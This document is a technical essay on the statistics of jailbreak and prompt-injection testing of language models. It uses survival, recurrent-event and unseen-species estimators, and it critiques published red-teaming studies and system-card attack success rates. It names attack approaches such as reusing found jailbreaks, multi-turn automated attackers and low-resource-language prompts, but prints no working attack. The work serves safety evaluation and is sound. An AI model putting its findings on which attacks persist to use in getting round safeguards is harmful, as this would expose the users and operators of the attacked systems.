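Bans have the same effect. If the chatbot never insulted anyone but monitoring caught and banned 5% of the remaining users on each attempt, leaks would again end 17% of runs.

The two questions also call for different regressions. A Cox model of the cause-specific hazard would show that fixing the insults had no effect on leaks. A Fine-Gray model, which models cumulative incidence, would show that the fix increased them. It uses an unusual quantity called the subdistribution hazard. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* explains that, under this definition, someone who has had the competing event stays in the risk set forever.

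Before the fix, for example, about 309 of 1,000 users are still trying on attempt 20, and 576 have left after getting an insult. About three of those still trying get a leak on that attempt. The cause-specific hazard is 3.1/309, or 1%, and the subdistribution hazard is 3.1/(309 + 576), or 0.35%. After the fix, both hazards are 1%.

Neither regression is wrong. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* notes that a characteristic can raise the hazard of an event without making the event more common, because the event's probability also depends on the competing hazard. The cause-specific hazard seems better for judging the model, since it doesn't change when someone fixes an unrelated weakness. The developer needs the cumulative incidence to forecast how many addresses will leak next month. The Fine-Gray model assumes that a change multiplies the subdistribution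 hazard by the same factor on every attempt. Here the factor is 1 on attempt 1 and 2.9 on attempt 20, so the single factor the regression reports would be a rough average.

### One discovery, hundreds of failures

Some attackers continue after the model fails. Someone who wants a steady supply of abusive messages will keep using a prompt that produces them, as people did with the "Narotica" jailbreak in WildChat.

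Suppose 100 attackers each try 40 different prompts, and two of them find one that works, both on their last try. Each of the two then sends the working prompt another 500 times, and it works 90% of the time. The log has 5,000 attempts and 902 failures, a per-attempt rate of 18%. But the 4,000 attempts to find a working prompt succeeded only twice, a rate of 0.05%.

The 902 failures measure the harm done, and the two discoveries measure how hard it is to break the model. If the developer blocks those two prompts, the per-attempt rate will fall by a factor of several hundred, but the next 100 attackers will have the same chance of finding a new prompt that works. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two when it scores automated attacks. Its measures include the number of unique confirmed vulnerabilities found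 per unit of time and how often a vulnerability can be triggered again in independent trials.

Survival curves for the first failure leave out reuse, because they drop everything after that failure. Medical statisticians include later events by using recurrent-event models, which they developed for data such as repeated hospital admissions. One of these, the Andersen-Gill model, extends the Cox model. According to *Comparison of statistical models for estimating intervention effects based on time-to-recurrent-event*, it gives all events the same baseline hazard, regardless of how many the person has already had.

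That assumption is badly wrong here. After attempt 40, the only users left are the two with working prompts, which make the model fail 90% of the time. An Andersen-Gill model with no information about earlier failures would treat the 98 users who left as if they were like these two. It would predict about 450 failures per user within 540 attempts, when the real average in the log is nine. Analysts usually adjust the standard errors for repeated events in the same person, but this widens the margin of error around the 450 without changing the estimate itself. The analyst could fix the Andersen-Gill model by adding each user's number of earlier failures as a variable that changes during the run.

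The models of Prentice, Williams and Peterson account for this by giving each successive failure its own baseline hazard. A user isn't at risk of a second failure until the first has happened. In the example, the hazard is 0.05% for a first failure and 90% for each later one. *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints* describes two versions, one that measures time from the start and one that measures it from the previous event. The second version suits reuse better, because someone with a working prompt needs about one attempt per failure, whether they found the prompt on attempt 4 or attempt 40.

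These models can also estimate a safeguard's effect on each failure separately. A filter that blocks known jailbreaks might leave the first failure as likely as before and nearly eliminate the later ones. The estimates for later failures need more caution because they include only users who found a working prompt. If a safeguard keeps beginners from finding one, only experts remain, and the safeguard may appear to make second failures more likely.

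Medical researchers use the simpler model, Andersen-Gill, far more often. Of the 301 papers in *Systematic review of methods used in prediction models with recurrent event data*, 152 used it and 41 used one of the Prentice, Williams and Peterson models. In 116 papers, the model included a frailty, which is a hidden trait that makes some people more prone to events throughout. A frailty could represent an attacker's skill, but it fits the reuse of a discovered attack less well. Skill would cause failures throughout the run, while reuse causes none before the discovery and a burst after it.

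### What removing duplicates fixes

A simpler remedy is to keep one copy of each prompt. In the example, this leaves 4,000 prompts, two of which worked, and gives the correct discovery rate of 0.05%. It works here because the attackers reused successful prompts word for word and never repeated a prompt that failed.

If an attacker pastes 500 different requests into the same template, a search for exact copies finds no duplicates. A looser match will group these prompts, but it may also merge prompts that exploit different weaknesses.

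The measured failure rate also depends on how the analyst counts copies of the same prompt. Suppose users send a prompt 20 times and it has a 5% chance of working each time. If the analyst keeps only the first copy, the prompt has a 5% chance of counting as a failure. If the analyst counts the prompt as a failure when any copy worked, the chance is 64%. The result is then an ASR@20 for that prompt and an ASR@3 for one that users sent three times.

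Removing duplicates across the whole log also erases the difference between a jailbreak that one person used 500 times and one that 500 people used once each. Keeping one copy per user preserves that difference. Neither method corrects for the stopping rule, because people who reword a hopeless request 20 times still contribute 20 distinct prompts.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take and gets a dangerous answer has no reason to ask again, and may not report the answer because she may not realise it is wrong. If that failure reaches 1,000 people once each, and five attackers trigger a different failure 1,000 times each, a reviewer who reads 60 failures picked at random will see about 50 from the attackers and ten from everyone else. Rarer failures that affect ordinary users may not appear in the sample at all.

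A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how much is missing. The analyst sorts n observed failures into kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once, called singletons. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

(number of singletons) / n.

We can see why by setting aside one of the n failures at random and treating it as the next one to arrive. Its kind is absent from the rest only if it is a singleton, which has probability singletons/n. The estimate is very slightly too high on average because this failure is compared with n − 1 others instead of n.

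Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fall into six kinds, three of which appear only once (singletons), so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%, compared with a true figure of 21%. They warn that such estimates are fragile in small samples. A fourth singleton among the 15 answers would have raised this one to 27%.

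The statistician Anne Chao's estimators address how many kinds remain unseen. If f₁ kinds have occurred once and f₂ twice, that number is at least about f₁²/(2f₂). This lower bound is close to the true number when all kinds are equally common. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains that Chao thought it unreasonable to estimate the total itself, because the unseen part could contain any number of extremely rare kinds.

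*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing. It treats a program's behaviours as species and a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to find bugs, as the ecologist collecting them. After 12 hours of testing an image library, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the code, 447 of them seen only once and 70 seen twice. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and Chao's formula put the number of unseen paths at about 1,430. Twelve hours later, after 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been seen just once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

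The chance of finding a new path was easier to estimate than the total number of paths. Chao's formula gave an estimated total of about 6,400 after 12 hours of fuzzing and about 5,200 after 24 hours, but by the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, already more than the second estimate.

### How retries make the unseen look smaller

Both methods rely on singletons, and a kind of failure stops being a singleton when an attacker triggers it again. Suppose 200 users each encountered one kind of failure. Of the 60 kinds in total, 40 affected one user each, 10 affected two users each, and 10 common ones affected the other 140 users. Suppose also that 30 of the 40 users with a unique failure were attackers who each triggered it ten times, while everyone else encountered their failure once.

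| | Counting users | Counting attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 200 | 470 |
| Kinds seen once | 40 | 10 |
| Kinds seen twice | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the next observation is a new kind | 20% | 2% |
| Unseen kinds, at least | 80 | 5 |

An analyst who counts attempts would conclude that the developer has found nearly every kind of failure. The different denominators explain only part of the gap. If one in five affected users brings a new kind of failure, new kinds should make up about 40 of every 470 logged failures. That is 8.5%, four times the estimate from attempts. The rest of the gap arises because an attacker's ten repeats aren't independent observations.

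Chao's second estimator, Chao2, applies the same formula to groups of observations and uses only whether a kind appears in each group. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) groups all the inputs from a fixed interval of time. In a deployment log, the natural way to group observations is by user.

Grouping also helps with the opposite problem, in which one skilled attacker finds 30 new kinds of failure in an afternoon and adds 30 singletons. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented example in which the 100th run of a program enters a long stretch of code that no earlier run had reached, and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain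 a singleton, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error to about a fifth of what it had been. For a log, the analyst would count the users with at least one singleton and divide by the total number of users.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose counting users to guide decisions about releasing software. If the 200 affected users came from a million whose conversations the developer had checked, the chance that the next user meets a new kind of failure would be about 40 in a million. But the "upper bound" holds only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 users, the estimate averaged 29% and the true value 28%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who needs an upper limit that holds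 more reliably should add a margin for sampling error.

They also warn against using bug reports for this purpose, because people usually file a bug once, no matter how many users it affects, so the list contains only singletons. A developer's collection of reported jailbreaks may have the same problem, especially if the developer pays only the first person to report each one. Complete logs avoid this, as long as the grader recognises the failures. Böhme notes that his guarantees cover only what the detection tool can identify. A dangerous medical answer that the grader passes as harmless, for example, won't enter any of these counts.

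The estimate can depend as much on how finely the analyst divides failures into kinds as on whether the analyst counts users or attempts. When *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sorted text from language models into very fine groups, nearly every item formed its own group, and the estimated chance that the next item would belong to a new group stayed near 100%. An analyst who instead sorts all failures into "violence", "fraud" and "other" will soon have no kind that has appeared only once, and the estimate will be zero. The kinds should probably match what a developer would fix separately.

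Even when failures are sorted into sensible kinds, different attackers may find few of the same ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held "zero-days" (security flaws unknown to the software's maker) each year. If jailbreaks are similar, most kinds of failure in a log will have been found by only one user, and the developer should expect many more that the log doesn't yet contain.

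### When attackers learn from what they find

Good-Turing assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A "blackbox" fuzzer meets this assumption because it generates its inputs the same way throughout. An attacker who learns from partial successes violates it, and so do most modern fuzzers. These "greybox" fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further, so their chance of finding a particular bug can rise over time. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

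In his image library example, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 just before the six-hour mark. Then the fuzzer broke into a new region, and by the end of the day it had found about 5,100. Nothing in the singletons at hour five indicated this increase. A log could look just as stable the week before someone invents a new style of jailbreak.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzers substantially understate the remaining risk in a greybox search. An engineer who trusted them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level they estimated.

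The existing corrections aren't accurate yet. The Reset estimator counts singletons only since the fuzzer last found something new, assuming that the fuzzer's behaviour has been constant since then. In Lee and Böhme's tests, its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Another estimator makes a separate estimate for each input that the fuzzer builds on, then combines them. Its estimates were typically too high by a factor of 10 to 100, even after Lee and Böhme improved it. For a safety decision, an overestimate is less dangerous than an underestimate.

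Adaptive bias shrinks as a greybox fuzzer runs out of new discoveries to adapt to. Nobody has shown that attackers on a public service reach such a point, and even fuzzers may take a very long time to get there. Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long tests of 32 programs and could identify a ceiling on the code reached for only one program. The estimators they tried predicted ceilings that the fuzzers later passed.

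Böhme suggests measuring the bias during the search by making a prediction and later checking it against what happened. A developer could do this every month. If the March log implies that 20% of affected users in April will meet a new kind of failure, and the real figure is 35%, then attackers are probably improving, or the users or the model have changed. In that case, the developer shouldn't rely on the estimate for May.

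## Experiments that repeat the attack

Topol pursued each goal until the model first failed or reached a limit of ten attempts, fixed in advance, and Talokar and colleagues did the same. No goal was abandoned early, so the Kaplan-Meier curve after each attempt is the share of goals on which the model hasn't yet failed.

Topol took 20 prompts from each of three HarmBench categories and sent them, word for word, to three small open models. Another language model graded the replies.

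| Model | Prompts that ever worked | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts | Reported "median time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than the other two models (p < 0.0001 in both log-rank tests), while chance could easily explain the gap between Llama and Qwen (p = 0.48). The category results are less certain. Qwen never failed on the 20 "general harm" prompts, but 20 prompts are too few to establish the complete resistance that Topol describes. If 14% of such prompts worked within ten attempts, a sample of 20 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time.

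Talokar and colleagues tested agents, models that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account. Their automated attacker, STING, combines several language models. It pursued 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 goals. Each attempt carries out one strategy over a conversation of up to ten turns, so ten attempts by STING involve far more effort than ten of Topol's. In English, STING succeeded on about 85% of goals against Qwen3-Next and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its success rates against DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 were between those two.

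The confidence intervals for STING's curves treat all 176 goals as independent, but the goals are 44 tasks with four wordings each, and results for the same task are probably related. If the wordings of each task always gave the same result, the experiment would contain only 44 independent goals, and the correct intervals would be about twice as wide.

### Summarising a curve when most goals never fail

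The last column of Topol's table is misleading. A median survival time is the attempt by which half the prompts have worked. Llama and Qwen have no median within the limit of ten attempts, because at least 90% of the prompts never worked. For Phi-3 Mini, survival was still 0.57 after five attempts and reached 0.48 by the tenth, so the median must lie between 6 and 10. Topol's figures appear to be medians for the successful prompts alone, excluding the censored ones. They make Llama and Phi-3 Mini look equally weak, although Phi-3 Mini failed on five times as many prompts. In the misinformation category, Llama's "median" of 7 comes from the only prompt of 20 that worked.

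Talokar and colleagues propose a summary that includes goals on which the model never fails. They call it restricted mean jailbreak discovery, or RMJD. It adds up the attack success rates for every budget up to the limit:

RMJD(10) = ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@10.

A goal that fails on the first strategy counts in all ten terms and contributes 10. One that fails on the tenth contributes 1, and one that never fails contributes 0. RMJD is the average of these contributions, which is 5.9 for the ten users in the earlier Kaplan-Meier example.

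RMJD can separate models that have the same final success rate. With ten strategies, it is 5 if a model fails on half the goals at the first strategy and never fails on the rest, but 0.5 if those failures come at the tenth strategy instead. Very different curves can also have the same RMJD. A model that fails on every goal at the sixth strategy also scores 5, even though a persistent attacker always succeeds against it. RMJD should therefore be reported with the curve, and a value computed for ten strategies can't be compared with one for five.

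### Whether the risk changes during a run

Topol found that Phi-3 Mini's hazard was highest on attempts 1 to 6 and calls these attempts a "vulnerability window". He suggests that developers could monitor users more closely or reset the conversation during such windows. But every attempt in his experiment began in a new conversation with the same text, so nothing carried over between attempts and there was nothing to reset.

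Differences in difficulty between prompts are enough to explain the window. Phi-3 Mini's survival figures imply an average hazard of about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts and 3% over the next five. If 45% of the prompts never worked and the other 55% had a 26% chance of working on every attempt, survival would be 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten, which are the values Topol measured. In that case, extra monitoring during the first six attempts would catch many successes, but later attempts at a prompt that can work would be just as likely to succeed as the first.

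Topol describes the hazards for Llama and Qwen as largely constant, based on six successes for Llama and four for Qwen. That is too few to tell a constant hazard from a rising or falling one.

In a real conversation the risk could change, because the model reads everything that came before. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied this in *Time-to-Inconsistency* with a different kind of failure. They asked nine models 700 factual questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and challenged the model up to eight times with fixed messages such as "Are you sure?" They counted a conversation as failed at the model's first wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

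The analysis focuses mainly on drift, a measure of how much the meaning of the user's messages changes. A large change from one message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o. This may partly reflect what the messages said. Some of the fixed challenges propose a specific wrong answer and others only express doubt, but the regressions don't control for the type of challenge. If the challenges that propose a wrong answer also differ most in wording from the others, the estimated effect of drift will include the effect of their persuasiveness.

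Greater cumulative drift, the sum of all the changes so far, was by contrast associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that cumulative drift is "genuinely protective", perhaps because models adapt to a changing conversation.

A simpler explanation may be that longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift, since a running total can only grow. Suppose every message after the first adds 0.5 to the total and drift has no effect on the answers. A conversation that fails on turn 2 has a total of 0.5, and one that fails on turn 8 has 3.5. A regression of survival time on total drift would find a perfect positive relationship, even though long survival causes the drift and not the reverse.

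This could affect the estimates of 1.4 to 2.6, which come from an accelerated failure time model. The model predicts how long a conversation lasts from summary figures, including its drift. If those figures cover only the turns up to the failure, they partly reveal when it happened. The records do appear to stop early. The dataset has 36,951 turns, which isn't a multiple of eight, or of nine if the opening question counts as a turn, so the conversations can't all be full length.

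The accuracy scores also look suspicious. Li and colleagues report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. One of the accelerated models scores 0.265 for survival to round 4 and 0.000 for survival to round 8. Predicting further ahead is normally harder, so a perfect score at the last round suggests a fault. Either the predictions contain information about how long the conversation lasted, or the score leaves out the conversations that reached the limit.

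Li and colleagues cross-checked the result with a Cox model that uses only the drift accumulated by each turn. It compares conversations that have reached the same turn, which avoids the problem of the growing total. Cumulative drift was protective in this model too, but differing difficulty could produce the same result. Suppose half the questions are shaky, with a 20% chance of failure after a small change of wording and 60% after a large one. The other half are solid, with chances of 2% and 6%. Some conversations begin with a large change and others with a small one, but all have a small change on turn 2. The hazard on turn 2 is 7.4% after a large first change and 10.1% after a small one. The large change removed more of the shaky questions, which lowers the hazard on turn 2 without any adaptation. Li and colleagues adjust for the subject and for four bands of difficulty, but questions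 within a band still differ.

Their own results also conflict with the idea that cumulative drift is protective. In a later analysis, they treat the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as the high-risk group, and report that its median survival was 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. If drift were protective, the high-risk group should have lasted longest.

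A cleaner test would take only the conversations in which the model was still correct at turn 4 and, separately for each question, compare those with more drift by then to those with less. The evidence that drift protects a model is weak until somebody runs that test.

Li and colleagues also turned their model into a warning system. It raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, and a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that didn't. The system would be useful if these results held up, but the evaluation covers only 140 conversations. They say they set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which should be more than 800 conversations.

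### Comparing attacks and languages

Repeated attempts also complicate comparisons between attacks. Talokar and colleagues score how much of each harmful task an agent completes. Qwen3-Next's average rose from 35.1 with AgentHarm's original prompts to 72.7 with STING, a multi-turn attack. Some of the gain may come from extra tries, because STING was scored on the best of up to ten strategies, each with up to ten turns, while the original prompts appear to have had one try each. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a matched baseline, in which the plain request gets as many tries as the attack. The comparison between STING and X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, is closer to this because each used five strategies. Against Qwen3-Next, STING scored 67.8 and X-Teaming 27.0, although X-Teaming was designed for chatbots, not agents.

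Stopping at the first success also affects these scores. If the first strategy achieves the goal, the score comes from that one conversation, whereas if every strategy fails, it is the best score from ten. The scores may therefore understate the difference between a weak agent and a strong one.

Talokar and colleagues compared languages using the Cox model with a separate baseline for each task. The table gives the 95% interval for each hazard ratio relative to English. A ratio above 1 means the agent failed sooner in that language than in English.

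| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | **1.04–1.64** |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | **1.11–1.79** |
| Hindi | **0.62–0.98** | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | **1.18–2.08** |
| Telugu | **0.44–0.74** | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals (in bold) exclude 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval, so some differences are probably real. But they don't follow a common pattern. Earlier research on chatbots found that models were easier to break in languages with little training data. Here, Telugu had the lowest hazard for Qwen3-Next and no clear effect for the other two agents.

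Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and found that Qwen3-Next often used its tools imperfectly in the languages with low ratios, such as Telugu, so the output didn't achieve the attacker's goal. STING counted these attempts as unsuccessful and moved on to the next strategy. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that the agent refused more often. The hazard in this experiment depends on how well the agent uses its tools as well as how readily it complies, so a more capable version might achieve the attacker's goal sooner without complying more readily.

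### A lower bound for each prompt

A survival curve describes a collection of prompts. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) instead give each prompt its own number, L. They choose L so that, for at least 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe reply comes on attempt L or later.

L is much smaller than the average time to a failure. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply once in 1,000 attempts, the average wait is 1,000 attempts, but there is a 10% chance of an unsafe reply within the first 105. The ideal L for that prompt is therefore 106.

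Nobody knows the true chance for a new prompt, so Davidov and colleagues estimate L in four steps:

1. Send each of a large set of training prompts to the model 500 times, and fit a second model that predicts the range of likely first-failure times from a prompt's text.
2. Take a separate set of prompts for calibration, and use a low percentile of each predicted range as a trial value of L.
3. Measure how often the first failure in the calibration set comes before the trial L.
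4. Repeat with different percentiles, and keep the highest one for which this happens at most 10% of the time.

The calibration corrects the predictions even when the second model is poor, though the bounds may then be too low to be useful. It also doesn't require the attempts on a prompt to be independent.

In the third step, checking an L of 1,000 can take 1,000 replies, so Davidov and colleagues check only a random selection of prompts. They weight each prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection, as an earlier section did for users who might have quit. Here the weights are exact because the experimenters set the probabilities themselves.

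They choose the probabilities π to minimise the average weight, and hence the random error. This means minimising the sum of 1/π while keeping the expected number of replies, the sum of Lπ, within the budget. The best π is proportional to 1/√L, up to a maximum of 1, so a prompt that needs 100 times as many replies as another is a tenth as likely to be selected. Giving every prompt the same expected number of replies would make it a hundredth as likely, and the few such prompts selected would have very large weights.

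In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million replies by completing sentences from a collection of 99,442. An automatic classifier flagged the toxic replies. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested. Without calibration, the bounds were too conservative.

The 90% is an average over all prompts. The guarantee would still hold if the bounds were right for all of the 90% of prompts that are harmless and wrong for all of the 10% that are dangerous. Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer can't pick the prompts with the highest bounds and assume 90% of those bounds are correct. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts, which may not be true once attackers change their methods.

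The method would be hard to apply directly to a deployment log. It allows the limit on attempts at a prompt to depend on the prompt's text but not on the replies, whereas users often decide whether to continue after reading a reply. The analyst would also have to estimate the weights, which Davidov and colleagues knew exactly. A developer could instead copy prompts from the log and run the experiment on those.

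### One attempt compared with hundreds

Some developers publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts in their system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and safety published when the model is released. These rates can be used to test the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, which assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers who had one attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. That prediction is close for ten attempts but 36 percentage points too high for 100.

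The same thing happens in other tests. Apart from the first two rows, the figures in this table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and all were measured without extra safeguards. "Extended thinking" is a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success | Predicted by the formula |
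|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 200 | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 200 | 31.6% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, extended thinking | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5, web browsing | 10 | 5.06% | 16.2% | 40% |
| Opus 4.6, web browsing | 10 | 0.49% | 2.8% | 4.8% |

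The measured rate is below the prediction in every row, so successes are concentrated in some of the scenarios. A simple model fits the first two rows. If 37% of scenarios resisted every attack and each attack on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, the success rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. The Beta model from an earlier section fits less well. When it is set to match the measured rates for one and 100 attempts, it predicts about 27.5% for ten.

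An "attempt" is something different in each kind of test, which affects how to read the gaps:

- In the tool-use test, the security firm Gray Swan draws the attacks from a pool that people wrote for a public competition. It selects attacks that have worked against several models, so each attempt is a finished attack and nothing improves between attempts.
- In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker refines its approach over 200 attempts. A success may therefore lead to others, and the attempts aren't independent even within one scenario.
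- In the browsing test, the attacker prepares ten attacks for each of 389 scenarios, but Anthropic counts only those that the model saw. A scenario may thus contain fewer than ten real attempts, which makes the formula's prediction too high.

The label "1 attempt" in the coding and computer-use tests is also ambiguous. It could mean the first attempt at each scenario or an average over all attempts. The computer-use figures for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which fits the 14 scenarios in Anthropic's later tests. With 14 scenarios, a first-attempt result could only be 0%, 7.1%, 14.3% and so on. But on an older version of the test, Anthropic gives 0.29% for Opus 4.6, which matches eight successes in 2,800 attempts (200 at each of 14 scenarios). The figure therefore seems to be an average over all attempts. With an attacker that improves as it goes, the true first-attempt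 rate could be lower.

On that older test, the rate for 200 attempts was 7.14%, or one scenario in 14, so all eight successes must have occurred in the same scenario. Eight successes spread at random across the 14 scenarios would have hit about six of them. Either that scenario was much easier than the others, or the attacker found something that worked and used it again.

Because successes cluster, lowering the success rate per attempt may not help against a persistent attacker. On the newer computer-use test with extended thinking, the success rate per attempt was 28.0% against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6, but within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against both models. In the earlier system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt against Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2% to 9.1%, while the share of scenarios in which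 the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The rise reflects one additional scenario and could be chance.

Newer models show the same clustering. In Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against Fable 5. They succeeded at least once in 6 of 14 scenarios, while the formula predicts success in more than 99% of scenarios.

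System cards are harder to compare because the tests keep changing. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Neither figure is comparable to a rate for ten or 100 attempts on the earlier benchmark. In web browsing, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, which is a strong result but would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

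Most other developers don't publish the figures needed for a similar test of independence. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success increased with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google and Meta published no figures by number of attempts.

### False alarms over many attempts

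When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that it and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in the tool-use test. The new success rate for Opus 4.5 with 100 attempts was 16.5%, down from the 63% reported in November. Grading may not explain the whole drop, because the new figure covers only instructions hidden in outside material, while the earlier card also included a combined test with direct attacks by the user. But the correction makes the first two rows of the table less reliable than the others, and it may have changed the shape of the curve as well as its height.

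False alarms add up over many attempts. If each harmless reply has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false "success" on a goal is 39.5% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100.

Missed failures have less effect as attempts accumulate. Suppose a model fails on 5% of attempts and the grader misses half of these failures. The measured rate for one attempt is 2.5%, but the measured ASR@100 is 92%, compared with a true figure of 99%. The gap is smaller because 100 attempts usually include several failures, and detecting any one of them is enough.

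Most of the failures that Topol's experiment recorded for its two stronger models, Llama and Qwen, could be grading errors. With ten attempts at each of 60 prompts, a false-alarm rate of 1% would by itself produce about six wrongly recorded failures. Topol recorded six failures for Llama and four for Qwen. His grader disagreed with human labels on 17.1% of 749 test cases, but the published figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed failures. The grader flagged only four of nearly 600 Qwen replies, so its false-alarm rate on them can't have been much above 0.7%, though a rate that low could still account for most of the four. Phi-3 Mini's 31 recorded failures are too many to explain this way unless the grader was much less accurate on its replies.

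Nguyen and colleagues applied several graders to their experiment, described earlier, with 100 replies to each of 50 unchanged requests.

| Grader | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Check for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | about 42% |

The refusal-phrase check counts any reply without a listed phrase as a success, including nonsense. It had counted no successes on the same 50 requests when each got one reply. Both results would be unsurprising if 3% to 6% of the replies to each request lacked the listed phrases. A researcher who tested this grader on 50 single replies might have thought it reliable.

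A grader's mistakes also depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack called "low-resource languages" on three models. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the refusal-phrase check and 2.7% according to the language-model grader. Of the 50 final replies they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. The graders also don't rank consistently from lenient to strict. The success rate for an attack called DeepInception was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model.

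The 50% in the table is uncertain because nobody has independently validated the language model as a grader on these replies, and the manual check relied on one person's judgement. The classifier's scoring model also chose the best candidate from each set of 100 replies, and it is unclear from the paper whether the language model graded the other 99. If it didn't, the 50% may leave out some real successes.

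The 63% figure assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over all goals, but they may be concentrated on a few topics that confuse the grader. If the average false-alarm rate is still 1% but all the false alarms fall on a tenth of the goals, about 10% of goals will have a false success after 100 attempts, and further attempts will add hardly any. As with real failures, the result for many attempts depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on their average rate.

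To keep false successes below 5% of goals, a grader can make at most about one false alarm per 2,000 harmless replies if there are 100 attempts per goal, and about five per million if there are 10,000. To be 95% confident of even the first rate, a researcher would need to check about 6,000 harmless replies and find no false alarms. Talokar and colleagues had people check 570 judgements about refusals and 260 about whether a step was complete. Of the replies that the step-completion judge had marked as complete, 99% really were. STING may be less exposed to false alarms than the other experiments because a success usually requires the judge to approve several steps in the same conversation.

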